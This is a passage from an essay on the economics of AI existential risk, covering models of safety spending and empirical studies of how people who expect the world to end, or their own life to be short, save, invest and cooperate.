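The best level of spending on prevention is 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. A greater danger therefore justifies more prevention, contrary to the paradox of doom. Spending rises proportionally less than the risk because each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and because giving up consumption hurts more as people have less of it.

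Extra danger does weaken the case for spending on AI risk if it comes from something other than AI. Jones notes that other extinction risks would lower the weight on the future in the model. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that some unpreventable catastrophe destroys the world at the end of the decade. Surviving the danger from AI is then worth half as much, and the best level of spending on AI risk falls from 15.8% to 8.3% of GDP, exactly as if the danger from AI had halved. So two people who both put the total danger at 50% could reasonably disagree about prevention. The one who thinks money could remove much of the danger should spend more than the one who thinks it comes mostly from other, unpreventable risks.

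Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, the effect of spending and the value of life. The average result was 8.1% of GDP, but a third of the simulations gave zero, mainly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Raising the maximum risk from 2% to 10% increased the average to 20.7% and reduced the share of zeros to about 13%.

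In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questioned the surveys behind the risk estimates and pointed out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. The second objection is serious because, if the main way to reduce the danger is to build AI more slowly, the main loss is the delay in AI's benefits, which a model of safety spending leaves out. Lashkari also put total AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, so Jones's main example would have society spend about sixteen times as much on safety as it was then investing in AI.

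In an earlier paper, Jones does weigh AI's benefits against its dangers, asking what one-time risk of killing everyone people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful as people get richer. In slides on this work, Jones (2025) reported that people should accept a risk of up to 33% if an extra dollar is a tenth as useful to someone who consumes ten times as much. If its usefulness falls faster than that, the limit drops to 2% or less. But if AI would also halve death rates, for example by curing cancer and heart disease, even these more cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%.

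Jones reasons that each person dies either of cancer or of AI, so only the total risk matters. Ordinary mortality is a background risk that makes gambling on AI more attractive, because people have less life to lose. But this applies only to people who care solely about their own lives, because a family line can survive cancer but not extinction.

### Speeding up and slowing down

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slowing technological development to avoid extinction could increase the risk. If the danger comes from having a certain level of technology, a society that stops at that level faces the same hazard every year until disaster strikes. Developing faster reduces the time spent at each dangerous level.

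Growth also changes how much consumption people will give up for safety. In the model, a society chooses this amount each year, and giving up more lowers the hazard. While the society is poor, extra consumption is very valuable, so it gives up nothing and the hazard rises with technology. Once it is rich, extra consumption adds little to wellbeing and there is more to lose, so it gives up some consumption for safety and the hazard falls. If the benefit from consumption levels off as people get richer, the hazard can fall fast enough for civilisation to have a chance of lasting indefinitely.

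In the main numerical example, the hazard is now about 0.1% a year and starts to fall in roughly 25 years. The chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because society skips ten years of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the 0.1% to match Stern's figure, so the 65% is not a forecast, and it should do little to reassure someone who thinks the hazard is now 10% a year.

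In this model, society still spends more on safety when it values the future more, and doubts about surviving make it value the future less, as Growiec and Prettner argue. But growing wealth increases spending on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that a permanent increase in technology affects safety policy about as much as a proportional cut in the discount rate.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion is weaker if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. Suppose each new AI system carries a fixed chance of disaster when a company first builds it. Building the same systems sooner doesn't remove any of those chances, though never building them would. Their results on safety spending also assume that governments respond well, and they accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse those results. In their December 2025 revision, they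 find that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

Slowing down can also provide time for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Following an example by the AI Futures Project, Gan puts the chance of an irreversible loss of human control during that period at 75%. A company could instead start by using all its computing power for safety research. Since computing power keeps growing, it could later develop AI at the original pace with a smaller share and use the rest for safety. That would reduce the risk to 8%, even if safety research were somewhat less productive than Gan's central estimate.

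Under this plan, customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and all of it over the first two. Gan doesn't weigh these losses against the lower risk. For a rough comparison, suppose five years of services at full speed are worth 100 and a catastrophe would destroy all of that value. Full speed then has an expected value of 25, and the safer plan about 80. A company that looks five years ahead should therefore choose the safer plan, but one that counts only the first two years of sales should choose full speed despite the 75% risk, because the safer plan would give it nothing to sell in that time.

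## Do people who expect the world to end stop investing in the future?

The savers, fishery owners and companies discussed so far have mostly been hypothetical, and they have always acted on their beliefs. Real people may say the end is near and still pay into their pensions. Economists have tested whether people act on such beliefs by studying followers of a doomsday preacher and people who feared nuclear war. Computer scientists have studied what players did in the last days of a game world that its makers were about to erase.

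### Five dollars now or $500 after the Rapture

Harold Camping, the president of Family Radio, a large American Christian network, announced that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011. God would take the saved to heaven, and everyone else would suffer on a ruined Earth until it was destroyed five months later. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars publicising the date and put up 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

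If Camping was right, money would be useless to everyone, saved or damned, after 21 May. In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) used this to test whether his followers sincerely believed the prediction. They set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on 8 and 15 May, and outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco on 14 May. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon, but they believe nobody can know the date, so they had no reason to treat 21 May as special.

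Each participant saw a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. The smallest amount they circled was their cutoff. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew a ball. If the participant had circled the amount on that ball, they got a cheque for that sum, payable in four weeks. Otherwise, they got a $5 cheque they could cash at once.

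Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. It rewards honesty because the participant's answer decides only which payment they get, while the ball sets the size of the later one. Someone who would accept $20 but gives a cutoff of $100 gains nothing by exaggerating, and if the ball sets the later payment at $50, they get the earlier payment even though they would have preferred the $50.

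The 29 Adventists had a median cutoff of $7 and an average of about $20, which is normal for experiments of this kind. Suppose someone is as impatient as the median Adventist but thinks there is a probability p that money will be worthless in four weeks. If they care only about the average payout, they should ask for $7/(1 − p).

| Credence that money will be worthless in four weeks | Smallest acceptable later payment |
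|---|---|
| 0% | $7 |
| 50% | $14 |
| 90% | $70 |
| 98.6% | $500 |

Of the 23 Family Radio followers, 22 had a cutoff of at least $500, and the other would accept $200. The typical follower therefore acted on a credence of at least 98.6%, which fits the complete certainty most professed in the questionnaire. The researchers had excluded four more people: two who weren't members, and a mother and daughter who had talked during the test.

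Augenblick and colleagues also varied how much it cost to act on the belief. Some participants' choices counted if one coin came up heads, and others' counted only if four coins did. If the world didn't end, a follower who refused every later sum would lose about $37 on average in the first group and less than $5 in the second. The two groups gave similar answers, but the sample was so small that only a large difference would have been visible.

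The followers chose in private, so they were not showing off to one another. They probably didn't refuse out of distrust either, since the Adventists trusted the same promise of payment for an extra $2. Followers may have felt that taking the later money was an act of doubt that could keep them out of heaven. This is harder to rule out, because someone who refused $500 for that reason would look just like someone who thought it worthless. The researchers wondered whether followers would also have turned down $5 million, but ethics rules kept them from offering sums that large.

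About half the people who read the consent form declined to take part, some because the test resembled gambling or work on the Sabbath. Those who declined were probably stricter believers than those who took part, so their absence probably didn't exaggerate the result.

The experiment is good evidence that people act on certainty about next month. It can't show whether they act on a 20% credence about the next ten years, because that credence should affect their choices much less than ordinary impatience over small sums does. On average, the Adventists gave a 40% chance that Judgment Day would come in their lifetime. Spread over 40 years, that is a hazard rate of about 1.3% a year, which should raise a $7 cutoff by less than a cent. Even a 70% credence in extinction within three years should raise it only to $7.22.

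Newspapers reported that some followers were emptying their bank accounts or closing their businesses, and several participants told the researchers they were making similar decisions. But most participants had also spent a lot of time spreading the warning. They had stopped investing in their earthly future and put some of the freed time into a cause they thought would matter after the world ended.

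When 21 May passed, members of an online forum for believers began proposing new dates within hours, most less than a day ahead. They continued until Camping declared on 23 May that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place. People who move the date instead of lowering their estimate of the hazard can keep a short horizon for years and go on making decisions that only an early end would justify.

### Believers without a date

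Far more people expect the end without setting a date for it. In *Irrational Exuberance in the U.S. Housing Market*, Crowe (2009) found in American survey data on religion and wealth that people with "end times" beliefs had about a third less net worth. A shorter time horizon would explain this, but Crowe prefers another explanation. Believers who use prophecy to read bad news as a sign that God's plan is on course may feel less need for savings to protect them against bad times. Both explanations predict the same gap in wealth, and poverty might also lead people to such beliefs.

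These beliefs may also reduce support for public investment. *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance* (Barker and Bearce, 2013) found that American believers in end-times theology were less likely than other Americans to support policies against global warming. Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?* quotes their estimate that belief in the Second Coming made people more than 12% less likely to agree strongly that the government should act. This resembles the paradox of doom, but these believers think God will decide when the world ends, and many of them look forward to it. People who dread a catastrophe that humans could prevent may respond differently.

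### Did fear of nuclear war reduce saving?

During the Cold War, many people without unusual religious beliefs thought a world war was likely, and most Americans assumed it would be nuclear. The economist Joel Slemrod spent a decade investigating whether this fear made people save less.

In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1982) compared the US private saving rate from 1948 to 1979 with the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* move closer to midnight when they think nuclear war has become more likely. After allowing for income, wealth and unemployment, he estimated that the saving rate was about 1.7 percentage points lower when the clock stood at two minutes to midnight than it would have been at twelve minutes, a drop of about a sixth from the average rate of 10.2%.

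An effect of that size is plausible. Slemrod calculated that a ten-point rise in the chance of nuclear war over roughly thirty years should reduce saving by 0.8 to 3.1 points, depending on how willing people are to shift spending between parts of their lives.

But the clock moved only eight times in those 32 years, and much else in the American economy changed between moves. The clock was also further from midnight in the 1970s than in the 1950s, yet Americans did not save more. Slemrod pointed out that Soviet weapons had multiplied by then, which made a war more deadly, and combining the clock with the size of the Soviet arsenal gave a closer fit. But since the arsenal grew for most of the period, anything else that gradually reduced saving could have produced the same fit. Slemrod did not consider the evidence decisive.

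*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1988) compares fear of war with private saving rates from 1981 to 1984 in twenty rich countries. Gallup had asked people to rate the chance of a world war within ten years on a scale from 0 to 10, and Slemrod used the share in each country who put it at 50% or more. In the United States, the share was 54.5% and the saving rate was 9.6%. In Japan, the figures were 38% and 19.3%. Sweden didn't fit the pattern, since only 30.3% of Swedes were so pessimistic but they saved as little as Americans did.

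Slemrod found that a country with ten percentage points more people expecting war had a saving rate 4.1 points lower, after controlling for economic growth, the age of the population, public pensions and how many older men worked. That is too large to be an effect of fear alone. If only those extra people changed their behaviour, their saving would have to fall by about 41% of their income, when the average country in the sample saved only about 15%. Other people in those countries were probably more worried too, but it is hard to believe that they made up the difference.

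The result also depends on giving large countries more weight. When Slemrod counted all twenty equally, the estimate fell to 2.2 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The end of the Cold War provides a rough check on the cross-country estimate. According to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992), the share of Americans who thought a world war at least 50% likely within ten years fell from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% in 1989. If the estimate measured the effect of fear, the US saving rate should have risen by more than nine percentage points, but it fell. Other influences could have hidden a small effect of fear, but they are unlikely to have hidden one that large.

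Confounding, in which a third factor affects both things a researcher is comparing, could explain the excess. The United States was a superpower, which gave its people reason to expect a world war to involve them. It also had easy consumer credit, which gave them less need to save. Fear and low saving could therefore appear together even if neither of these facts caused the other.

A better approach is to compare people within one country, as Russett and Slemrod did with two telephone surveys in April and October 1990. Americans who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be adding to their savings rather than running them down, and they planned to save less. This held after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. It is the strongest of Slemrod's results, because differences between countries in habits and credit markets can't explain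 it. But the surveys don't establish that fear of war reduced saving, since people who are gloomy about war may also be gloomy about other things that affect saving.

Russett (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, reexamined the history of US saving using a new series of public opinion polls and the Doomsday Clock. War expectations reduced saving in "much of" the period from 1948 to 1993, which supports Slemrod's idea but suggests the effect wasn't constant. Few researchers have followed this up. Kause (2026) reviewed work on what people believe, feel and do about nuclear weapons, and found renewed interest but not yet a coherent research community.

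Fear can also make people save more. *Policy Uncertainty and Household Savings* (Giavazzi and McMahon, 2012) found that German households saved more when political uncertainty rose before the 1998 election. They expected to be alive after the election and wanted to be prepared for whatever the winners did. Some people who feared nuclear war must have reasoned the same way, although in a 1963 poll that Slemrod cites, 89% of Americans put their chance of surviving one at 50% or less. Total saving shows only the net effect of some people saving less because they expected to die and others saving more because they might survive.

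Taken together, the studies make it likely that fear of nuclear war reduced American saving somewhat. They don't tell us reliably by how much.

### The last days of a game world

Besides saving, people invest in the future by learning skills, building things and keeping up good relations with others. Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017), in *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, studied several of these at once in *ArcheAge*, an online fantasy game in which thousands of players fight, trade, farm and build houses. Before releasing the game, its Korean developer ran a trial for about eleven weeks, from December 2011 to February 2012, and then deleted every character and all their property. The researchers obtained about 275 million records of what 81,174 players did. Players knew roughly when the trial would end and that the developer was recording them, according to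 the University at Buffalo's *People remain calm as the world ends, video game study suggests* (2017).

The share of their wealth that players spent each week rose early in the trial, levelled off in the fourth week and may have dipped slightly at the end. Kang and colleagues had expected players instead to spend their money as the end approached, since it would soon be worthless. They suggest that players bought things earlier to have time to enjoy them.

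There was no general breakdown of order either. The game treats killing a character of one's own race as murder and penalises it. Murders were common in the first weeks, became rarer, and then rose again relative to permitted killings in roughly the last third of the trial. In the final two weeks, 334 players committed at least one murder. That is 0.4% of everyone who ever took part, but a higher share of those still playing, since many had already left. Some of these players had been killing throughout the trial, while others killed much more towards the end.

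Kang and colleagues then compared players who stayed until the erasure with players who had quit earlier. For each player, they looked for actions the player took far more or far less often on the last day than on ordinary days.

| | Stayed until the erasure | Quit earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Did more on the last day | Exchanging mail, making and trading items, forming groups | Exchanging mail, making and trading items, deleting their own characters, killing other players |
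| Did less on the last day | Gaining levels, changing abilities, completing quests | Gaining levels, changing abilities, completing quests |

Players who quit and players who stayed until the end both stopped improving their characters. Killing ranked sixth among the actions that increased for those who quit, but only 48th for those who stayed. Neither group had to worry about penalties, so the lack of consequences alone can't explain who turned violent. Those who quit had often lost interest in the game, whereas those who stayed were more attached to it and were spending their last hours with others in the same position. Chat in the group channels was no gloomier at the end, and in one channel it grew steadily more cheerful.

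The players' good behavior doesn't show that people would behave as well before a real catastrophe, because the players' lives outside the game continued, and so did many of their friendships. They could also expect a new world to replace the old one, since three trials had come before and another was to follow.

Most importantly, players had little to gain from stealing, because anything they stole would disappear along with everything else. In laboratory games with a known last round, by contrast, participants can betray a partner and take real money home. *ArcheAge* is therefore better evidence of whether people abandon long-term projects than of whether they cheat when they can gain from it.

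### Losing the point of a project

Discounting explains why a player stops gaining levels they will never use. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that the prospect of extinction could also undermine projects people would have time to finish. By "afterlife" he means the lives of other people after one's own death.

Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after our death. In a second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone has become infertile, so humanity will end when the people now alive die. Neither case shortens our own lives, so on the standard theory, someone who cares only about their own life should save for retirement just as before.

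Scheffler thinks that most of us would nevertheless lose heart. It would seem pointless to look for a cure for cancer that might take many decades, or to strengthen buildings against earthquakes far in the future. He suspects that much art and scholarship would lose its appeal too, even for people who never thought they were working for posterity, because these activities get part of their meaning from belonging to something that will continue. If he is right, we depend more than we realise on the survival of people we will never meet.

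Discounting the future gives people a reason to take what they can now. But Scheffler argues that expecting the world to end also makes some present activities less valuable, along with the money and status that people want for the sake of those activities.

Suppose a scientist could win funding for a project by stealing a colleague's idea. The project is worth 10 to the scientist, and the guilt and lost friendship would take away 6, so the theft would leave them better off. If they learn that there will be no later generations and the project's value to them falls to 4, the theft would leave them worse off. A person who gives up their ambitions may therefore have less reason to cheat, provided they still care about the people around them.

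Harry Frankfurt, in a reply printed in the same book, argued that a great deal would keep its value without a human future, because people enjoy music, friendship and solving hard problems for their own sake. Susan Wolf, another of the book's commentators, thought that people facing the end together might find a reason to go on in comforting and caring for one another. She also questioned whether despair would be justified. Humanity will die out eventually anyway, and we don't think this makes today's work pointless, so it isn't obvious why an earlier end should.

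Wolf's last point is less persuasive for projects that need a minimum amount of time. A cancer cure that takes 50 years to develop is worth pursuing if humanity has a million years left but useless if it has 40. Still, she and Frankfurt are right that many activities don't depend on a distant result, and the *ArcheAge* players' behaviour fits this distinction. They dropped quests and levels, which they had mostly pursued for later rewards, and spent more time writing to one another and forming groups.

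The game does not test Scheffler's claim, however, because the players' own characters were going to disappear along with everyone else's. Camping's followers and the Americans who feared nuclear war also expected to lose their own futures as well as humanity's. None of these cases shows how people would behave if they were sure of living a full life but thought that nobody would come after them.

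Scheffler's argument also gives no reason to expect restraint from people who want things they can enjoy at once. Stealing to pay for a comfortable last year, or to get their family to safety, can still seem worthwhile to someone who expects no future generations.

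## How do people behave when they learn their own life will be short?

Camping's followers and the Americans who feared nuclear war differed from other people in religion or temperament as well as in how long they expected the world to last. Huntington disease allows a cleaner comparison. It is an inherited brain disorder that gradually damages movement, thinking and mood. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and everyone who inherits it develops the disease unless they die of something else first. There is no cure. Since 1993, people have been able to take a blood test to find out whether they carry the mutation.

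Two siblings with the same sick parent and the same odds can therefore take the test at 25 and learn that their life expectancies are 60 and 80. A belief in catastrophe can imply a change of similar size. If a 25-year-old who expected to live to 80 came to believe they had a 2.2% risk of dying in a catastrophe every year from then on, their life expectancy would fall to about 57. If they thought the danger would end after ten years, it would fall to about 70.

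### What carriers stop investing in

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2012), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who learned from a genetic test whether they carried the Huntington's disease mutation. Among those tested before age 30 and before they had symptoms, 66% of non-carriers completed a bachelor's degree, compared with 36% of carriers. The two groups had been about equally likely to finish high school, before they took the test. Carriers and non-carriers tested between 35 and 45, when most had already finished their education, had similar levels of education. Both checks suggest that the test result caused the gap.

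Other people learn they have the disease when symptoms appear. Those whose symptoms began between 17 and 24 were 14 percentage points less likely to start college than people who had no symptoms by 30, and 33 points less likely to finish. Those whose symptoms began between 25 and 30 were just as likely to start but 14 points less likely to finish. Mental ability declined very little in the first few years of symptoms, so the illness itself probably didn't stop them from studying.

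Carriers could make these choices without becoming more impatient. Using a 3% discount rate for everyone, Oster and colleagues estimated that a college degree adds about $330,000 to the lifetime earnings of a 25-year-old without the disease, compared with a high school diploma. For a carrier whose symptoms start early, it adds about $153,000, because the carrier has fewer working years in which to benefit from the degree. This resembles the case of a known extinction date, where the discount rate stays the same but the future is shorter.

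Carriers also had less reason to protect their health. Among people who had ever smoked, 62.5% of those who tested positive were still smoking, compared with 34.5% of those who tested negative. Oster and colleagues calculated that quitting at 40 reduces the chance of dying from smoking by less than one percentage point for someone who would otherwise die at 50, but by 7.5 points for someone who would otherwise die at 70. In Jones's model, too, an unavoidable danger weakens the case for spending to prevent other dangers.

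About 10% of the people with the earliest symptoms finished college, though they could expect almost no working life afterwards. Some students presumably enjoy college or value it for its own sake. Hardly any of these people took job training to win a promotion, since few people train for a promotion they will never get. This pattern supports Frankfurt's view that some activities keep their value without a long future.

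Growing up with a sick parent could also hold back a person's education. Vazquez, Lin and colleagues (*Higher educational attainment in Huntington disease families*, 2026) studied 14,392 people who had one parent with the disease. About 84.5% of those whose parent fell ill at 45 or later had completed at least upper-secondary school, compared with 80.7% of those whose parent fell ill before 25. Carriers also had somewhat less schooling than non-carriers, but few people take the test before leaving school, so knowing that their life will be short can't explain most of that difference. A sick parent is unlikely to explain the gap in college degrees, however. When Oster and colleagues compared members of the same family, non-carriers were still about 34 percentage points more likely than carriers to finish a degree.

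### How strong is the response?

Economists describe the strength of a response like this as an elasticity. The 2012 working paper gives an elasticity of 0.40 for completing college, which means a 10% longer life expectancy would raise the number of graduates by about 4%. The version published in 2013 gives about 1.0 for attending college, so the same change would raise attendance by about 10%.

The choice of comparison probably explains much of the gap, although attending and completing college are also different outcomes. The working paper's estimate for completing college is 0.41 when based on when people's symptoms began and 0.89 when based on gene tests. Oster and colleagues preferred the first because the few people who seek a test may be unusual. The published figure is much closer to the second, which suggests that it relies more on the test results.

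People who choose to take the test may be the most likely to change their plans because of it, so the larger figure could exaggerate how strongly most people would respond. It is also unclear how much of the response came from bad news. Carriers who took the test got about as much education as people at risk who never took it, while non-carriers got more. Oster and colleagues suggest that people who sought the test would have got more education than average anyway. If so, learning that they were carriers held them back. Alternatively, good news may have encouraged the non-carriers, and bad news may have had little effect.

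### Most people at risk don't want to know

In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey followed 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk for Huntington disease and had not taken the test. Fewer than 10% took it over about ten years, although the laboratory cost was only $200 to $300. In the 2011 draft of the study, 60% said that a preference for living with uncertainty was an important reason for not testing, while only 20% said this of the financial cost. *Fear of health insurance loss among individuals at risk for Huntington disease* (Oster, Dorsey and colleagues, 2008) found that those who did take the test were most concerned about losing insurance.

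Researchers regularly examined the 1,001 participants for signs of the disease but did not tell them the results. As the signs became clearer and the actual chance of carrying the mutation rose from about 50% towards 100%, participants' own estimates rose only from about 40% to just over 50%. Participants whom the examiner was at least 99% sure had the disease put their chance at 52% on average, and 11% of them said they had no chance. In calculating the actual chances, Oster and colleagues allowed for the possibility that some people missed signs a trained examiner would notice.

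Participants who were sure they carried the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire as those who were sure they did not. They were also more likely to divorce, have a pregnancy and make major financial changes. People who were unsure behaved like non-carriers. If they had responded in proportion to the risk, someone with a 50% chance would have fallen about halfway between the two groups. Even people whose symptoms implied a chance above 90% behaved largely like non-carriers, although there was some sign that they retired earlier.

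Not everyone at risk is optimistic. In interviews reported in *Risk perception before and after presymptomatic genetic testing for Huntington's disease*, nine people said they took ordinary lapses, such as dropping their keys, for symptoms. One had been "almost certain" of having the disease. After a normal result, five people struggled to accept that they were no longer at risk. These people had chosen to take the test, so they may have been more anxious than the majority who avoid it.

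### Why a false belief can be worth holding

Oster and colleagues explain the optimism with the theory of optimal expectations, which Brunnermeier and Parker proposed in 2005. It assumes that people get satisfaction from anticipating the future as well as from living through it. Until they know the truth, they can believe what they like, perhaps by ignoring symptoms, but they have to act on what they believe. Optimism makes the wait more pleasant but can lead to bad decisions.

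Suppose a healthy future is worth 1 and a future with the disease is worth 0 to someone who has planned for the future they get. Having planned for the wrong future lowers the value by 0.5, and looking forward to something is worth 0.4 times as much as living through it. A person who believes they are healthy gets 0.4 from looking forward to a healthy future. If their actual chance of disease is 70%, planning for a long life then gives them −0.05 on average (0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5), for a total of 0.35.

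To plan for illness, the person has to admit at least a 50% chance of it, which reduces their pleasure in anticipating the future to 0.1. Better planning raises the average outcome to 0.15, but the two add up to only 0.25, so the person is better off in denial.

| Actual chance of disease | Believes they are healthy, plans for a long life | Admits a 50% chance, plans for illness | Takes the test, ignoring its cost |
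|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

A person who refuses the test does best to plan for a long life until the actual risk reaches 80%. If they took no pleasure in looking forward to the future, they would do best to switch at 50%. That pleasure also makes the test less attractive. At a 50% risk, the test is worth only 0.05 more than denial, so even a small cost or inconvenience could put someone off. If looking forward mattered a little more, they would refuse even a free test. In the 2011 draft, Oster and colleagues estimated that making the test free would raise the share of people taking it from 5% to only 10%.

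If people treat a global catastrophe the same way, those who say the chance is 20% or 50% may live much like those who say it is zero, and perhaps only those who are nearly certain would change their lives. Camping's followers, who acted on a credence of at least 98.6%, fit this pattern.

People could also have a high threshold without deceiving themselves, because some mistakes are much worse than others. If retiring early and staying healthy were nine times as bad as working on and falling ill, a person with accurate beliefs should keep working until the risk of disease passed 90%. Oster and colleagues doubt that this explains their results. When they asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire too early or too late, the answers split evenly. The explanation also doesn't account for the participants' false beliefs.

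Such a large imbalance is plausible for a global catastrophe, however. People who spend everything could be poor for decades if they survive, whereas if they save and then die, they miss only the pleasure of spending a little more. An AI researcher who sees a 30% chance of extinction but keeps paying into a pension may therefore be neither insincere nor in denial.

### When people expect to live longer

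If a shorter life discourages investment, a longer one should encourage it. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009), in *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, tested this in Sri Lanka, where the risk of dying in pregnancy or childbirth fell by 70% between 1946 and 1953. The fall raised girls' life expectancy at age 15 by 4.1% but did not affect boys', so boys served as a comparison group. Girls' years of education rose by 4.0%, which implies an elasticity of schooling with respect to life expectancy of about 1. They estimate that each extra year of life expectancy added 0.11 years of schooling.

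Baranov and Kohler, in *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, found a similar effect in Malawi, where the government began offering free HIV treatment in 2004. They compared households at different distances from clinics, before and after treatment began. Halving the distance to a clinic, by about 6 kilometres on average, raised people's estimates of their life expectancy by about six years. It also made them ten percentage points more likely to have any savings and gave their children an extra 0.3 years of schooling.

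The effects were similar among people without HIV, who had not regained their health through treatment but now had less reason to fear a future infection. Reported earnings did not change, and people spent no more on clothing or fertiliser, so higher income probably did not cause the extra saving. Baranov and Kohler could not rule out that relief from worry contributed by improving people's mental health.

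Saving might not have increased, since someone who expects more healthy working years may need to save less for old age. Baranov and Kohler estimate that each extra year of life expectancy raises the saving rate by 0.2 percentage points. Their estimate provides a rough check on Slemrod's calculation that a ten-point rise in the chance of nuclear war over thirty years should reduce saving by 0.8 to 3.1 points. Such a rise would cut life expectancy by about four years for someone with 55 years left, which at the Malawian rate would lower their saving by 0.8 points, the bottom of Slemrod's range. Saving habits in rural Malawi and the United States differ greatly, but the result adds to the evidence that fear of war had a modest effect on saving.

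Information affects people's plans only if it changes their beliefs for long enough. Baranov and Kohler describe an earlier study by Rebecca Thornton in which people who learned their HIV status changed their beliefs about it only briefly. Thornton detected no effect on saving, spending or employment.

### Little time left

Seriously ill people respond to a short future in different ways. *Patients' considerations of time toxicity when assessing cancer treatments with marginal benefit* describes interviews with 100 people with advanced cancer about hypothetical treatments that would delay the growth of their disease without extending their lives. Without prompting, 46 of them mentioned the time treatment would take. These patients wanted a longer delay before they would accept treatment. Having little time left seems to have made them more careful about how they used it.

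Other patients avoid decisions about the time they have left. *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness* suggests that people put off planning their final care because the grief and fear come at once, while the benefits seem distant. Some cancer doctors prescribe chemotherapy near the end of life to avoid a difficult conversation. A shorter life expectancy should make planning for death more urgent, so it can't explain this avoidance.

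### Where the comparison breaks down

Huntington disease shortens life and eventually affects judgement. *Executive Impairment in Huntington's Disease* summarises a small experiment in which patients tended to make high-risk choices even when they understood the long-term consequences, possibly because the disease had changed how they assessed rewards. *Safer Attitude to Risky Decision-Making in Premanifest Huntington's Disease Subjects* reports more cautious choices among carriers who had no symptoms yet. Recklessness in a patient may be a symptom of the disease, so it is poor evidence of how a healthy person would respond to a short future. Illness also limits what people can do with their remaining time, whereas someone who expects an AI catastrophe may stay healthy and keep running a company until it happens.

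People with a fatal disease also usually expect others to outlive them. *Qualitative insights from partners of individuals with Huntington's disease* quotes a 32-year-old man who planned to work harder so that he and his partner would be financially secure when the illness came. A 49-year-old woman had looked for a well-paid job that she could leave and return to if her partner fell ill. Carriers themselves can save for a spouse or children, and may keep promises because they care how those people will remember them. Extinction would remove these reasons for restraint.

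## Does a foreseeable end destroy cooperation?

People with a fatal disease may keep promises for the sake of those who will outlive them. Rival companies usually have a more selfish reason: if one breaks an agreement, the other will stop cooperating. This reason weakens if both can foresee the end of their dealings, and under some assumptions it disappears.

Game theorists label the four payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma with letters. R, the reward, is what each side gets if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, is what each gets if both defect. If only one side defects, it gets T, the temptation, and the other gets S, the sucker's payoff. In the opening example of two AI companies, T was 4, R was 3, P was 1 and S was 0.

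Now suppose T is 5 and the companies will deal with each other exactly ten times. In the tenth round, neither has to fear punishment later, so each does better by defecting whatever its rival does. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, so they know that cooperating then won't lead to cooperation in the tenth, and they defect in the ninth too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, rules out cooperation in the eighth round, and so on back to the first. Each company ends up with 10 points instead of the 30 it would have earned from ten rounds of cooperation.

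The argument only works if both companies know which round is the last. Harold Camping's followers had a date for the end of the world, but hardly anyone who worries about AI has a date for catastrophe. Someone who expects a 3% chance of catastrophe every year always sees a 97% chance of reaching the next year, so a game with no fixed end is a better model of that belief.

### When there may always be another round

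Suppose each company follows a strategy known as grim trigger. It cooperates until its rival defects, and then defects forever. Let each round last a year, and let δ be a company's discount factor from one year to the next. A company that always cooperates with a grim-trigger rival gets R every year, which is worth:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A company that defects gets T once and P every year after that:

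T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T at 5, R at 3 and P at 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Suppose a company's discount factor is 0.97 without any risk of catastrophe. A 3% yearly chance of catastrophe lowers it to 0.97 × 0.97, or 0.941, which is still far above 0.5. But suppose a company that breaks the agreement would capture most of a new market, so that T is 41. The threshold is then 38/40, or 0.95, and the 3% risk changes the company's best choice from keeping the agreement to breaking it.

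| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Discount factor | T = 5 (threshold 0.5) | T = 41 (threshold 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.970 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
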